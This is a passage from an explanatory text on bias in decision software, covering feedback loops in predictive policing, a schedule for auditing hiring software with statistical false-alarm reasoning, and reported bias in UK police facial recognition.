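| 1 | 87 | 63 | 58% |
| 5 | 227 | 123 | 65% |
| 20 | 752 | 348 | 68% |

After 20 months, district A appears to have more than twice as much crime as district B, although nothing has changed except where the police looked. Retraining the software on these records would reinforce the mistake. Dividing the patrols in proportion to recorded crime would keep A's share at about 52% but never correct the original error.

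Counting crimes per patrol exposes the problem, because 35 crimes for seven patrols is the same rate as 15 for three. The police could also send some patrols to randomly chosen places. Crimes that residents report depend less on patrols, but people in some districts may call the police less often.

In hiring, the equivalent of random patrols is to interview a few randomly chosen applicants who meet the basic requirements but whom the screening software would have rejected. The employer should also record which decisions the software influenced, so that the next team does not mistake those decisions for independent evidence.

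### What to monitor and when to stop

No study establishes the best schedule for monitoring hiring software, but a team could start with this one:

| What to check | How often | What triggers an investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rates by group, for each position | Monthly, if there are enough applicants | An impact ratio below 0.8 or a significant gap |
| True positive rates, from a random sample of decisions | Every six months | A gap above the limit set before release |
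| Makeup of the applicant pool | Monthly | A group's share halves or doubles |
| Complaints and appeals | Weekly | Any serious fault that the team can reproduce |
| Scores for a fixed set of test résumés | After every change to the model, prompt or cutoff | Different scores or a new gap |
| All stages of hiring, by an independent auditor | Yearly, and after a major change | Any unexplained disparity |

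The fixed résumés help distinguish two kinds of drift. If their scores stay the same while selection rates change, the applicants or recruiters have probably changed. If their scores change, the software has changed, perhaps because the vendor updated it without telling anyone. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With 12 monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% if no disparity exists. Requiring two significant results in a row reduces that chance to less than 3% but delays action by at least a month. A team might therefore investigate after the first significant result and suspend the software for that position after the second. It should withdraw the software if it cannot find the cause by a fixed date or if a correction fails retesting.

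The organization should write these rules down in advance, because people who depend on the software may resist them. British police use face recognition to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, officials had known for over a year that the system was biased. They introduced a measure to reduce the bias, but police forces complained that it produced fewer potential suspects and got it overturned.

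Tests by the National Physical Laboratory found that, in some circumstances, the police facial recognition system's false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that the rate for Black women was 9.9%. The police database was running an old version of the software, and the vendor told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced the bias. The government said it had bought a new algorithm and would pilot it, but a UK parliamentary committee asked whether police outside the pilot were still using the old one.

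Replacing faulty hiring software does not help the applicants it has already rejected. An employer that finds a fault can run the stored applications through the corrected version, contact the applicants whose results change, and offer them an interview for the next suitable job.
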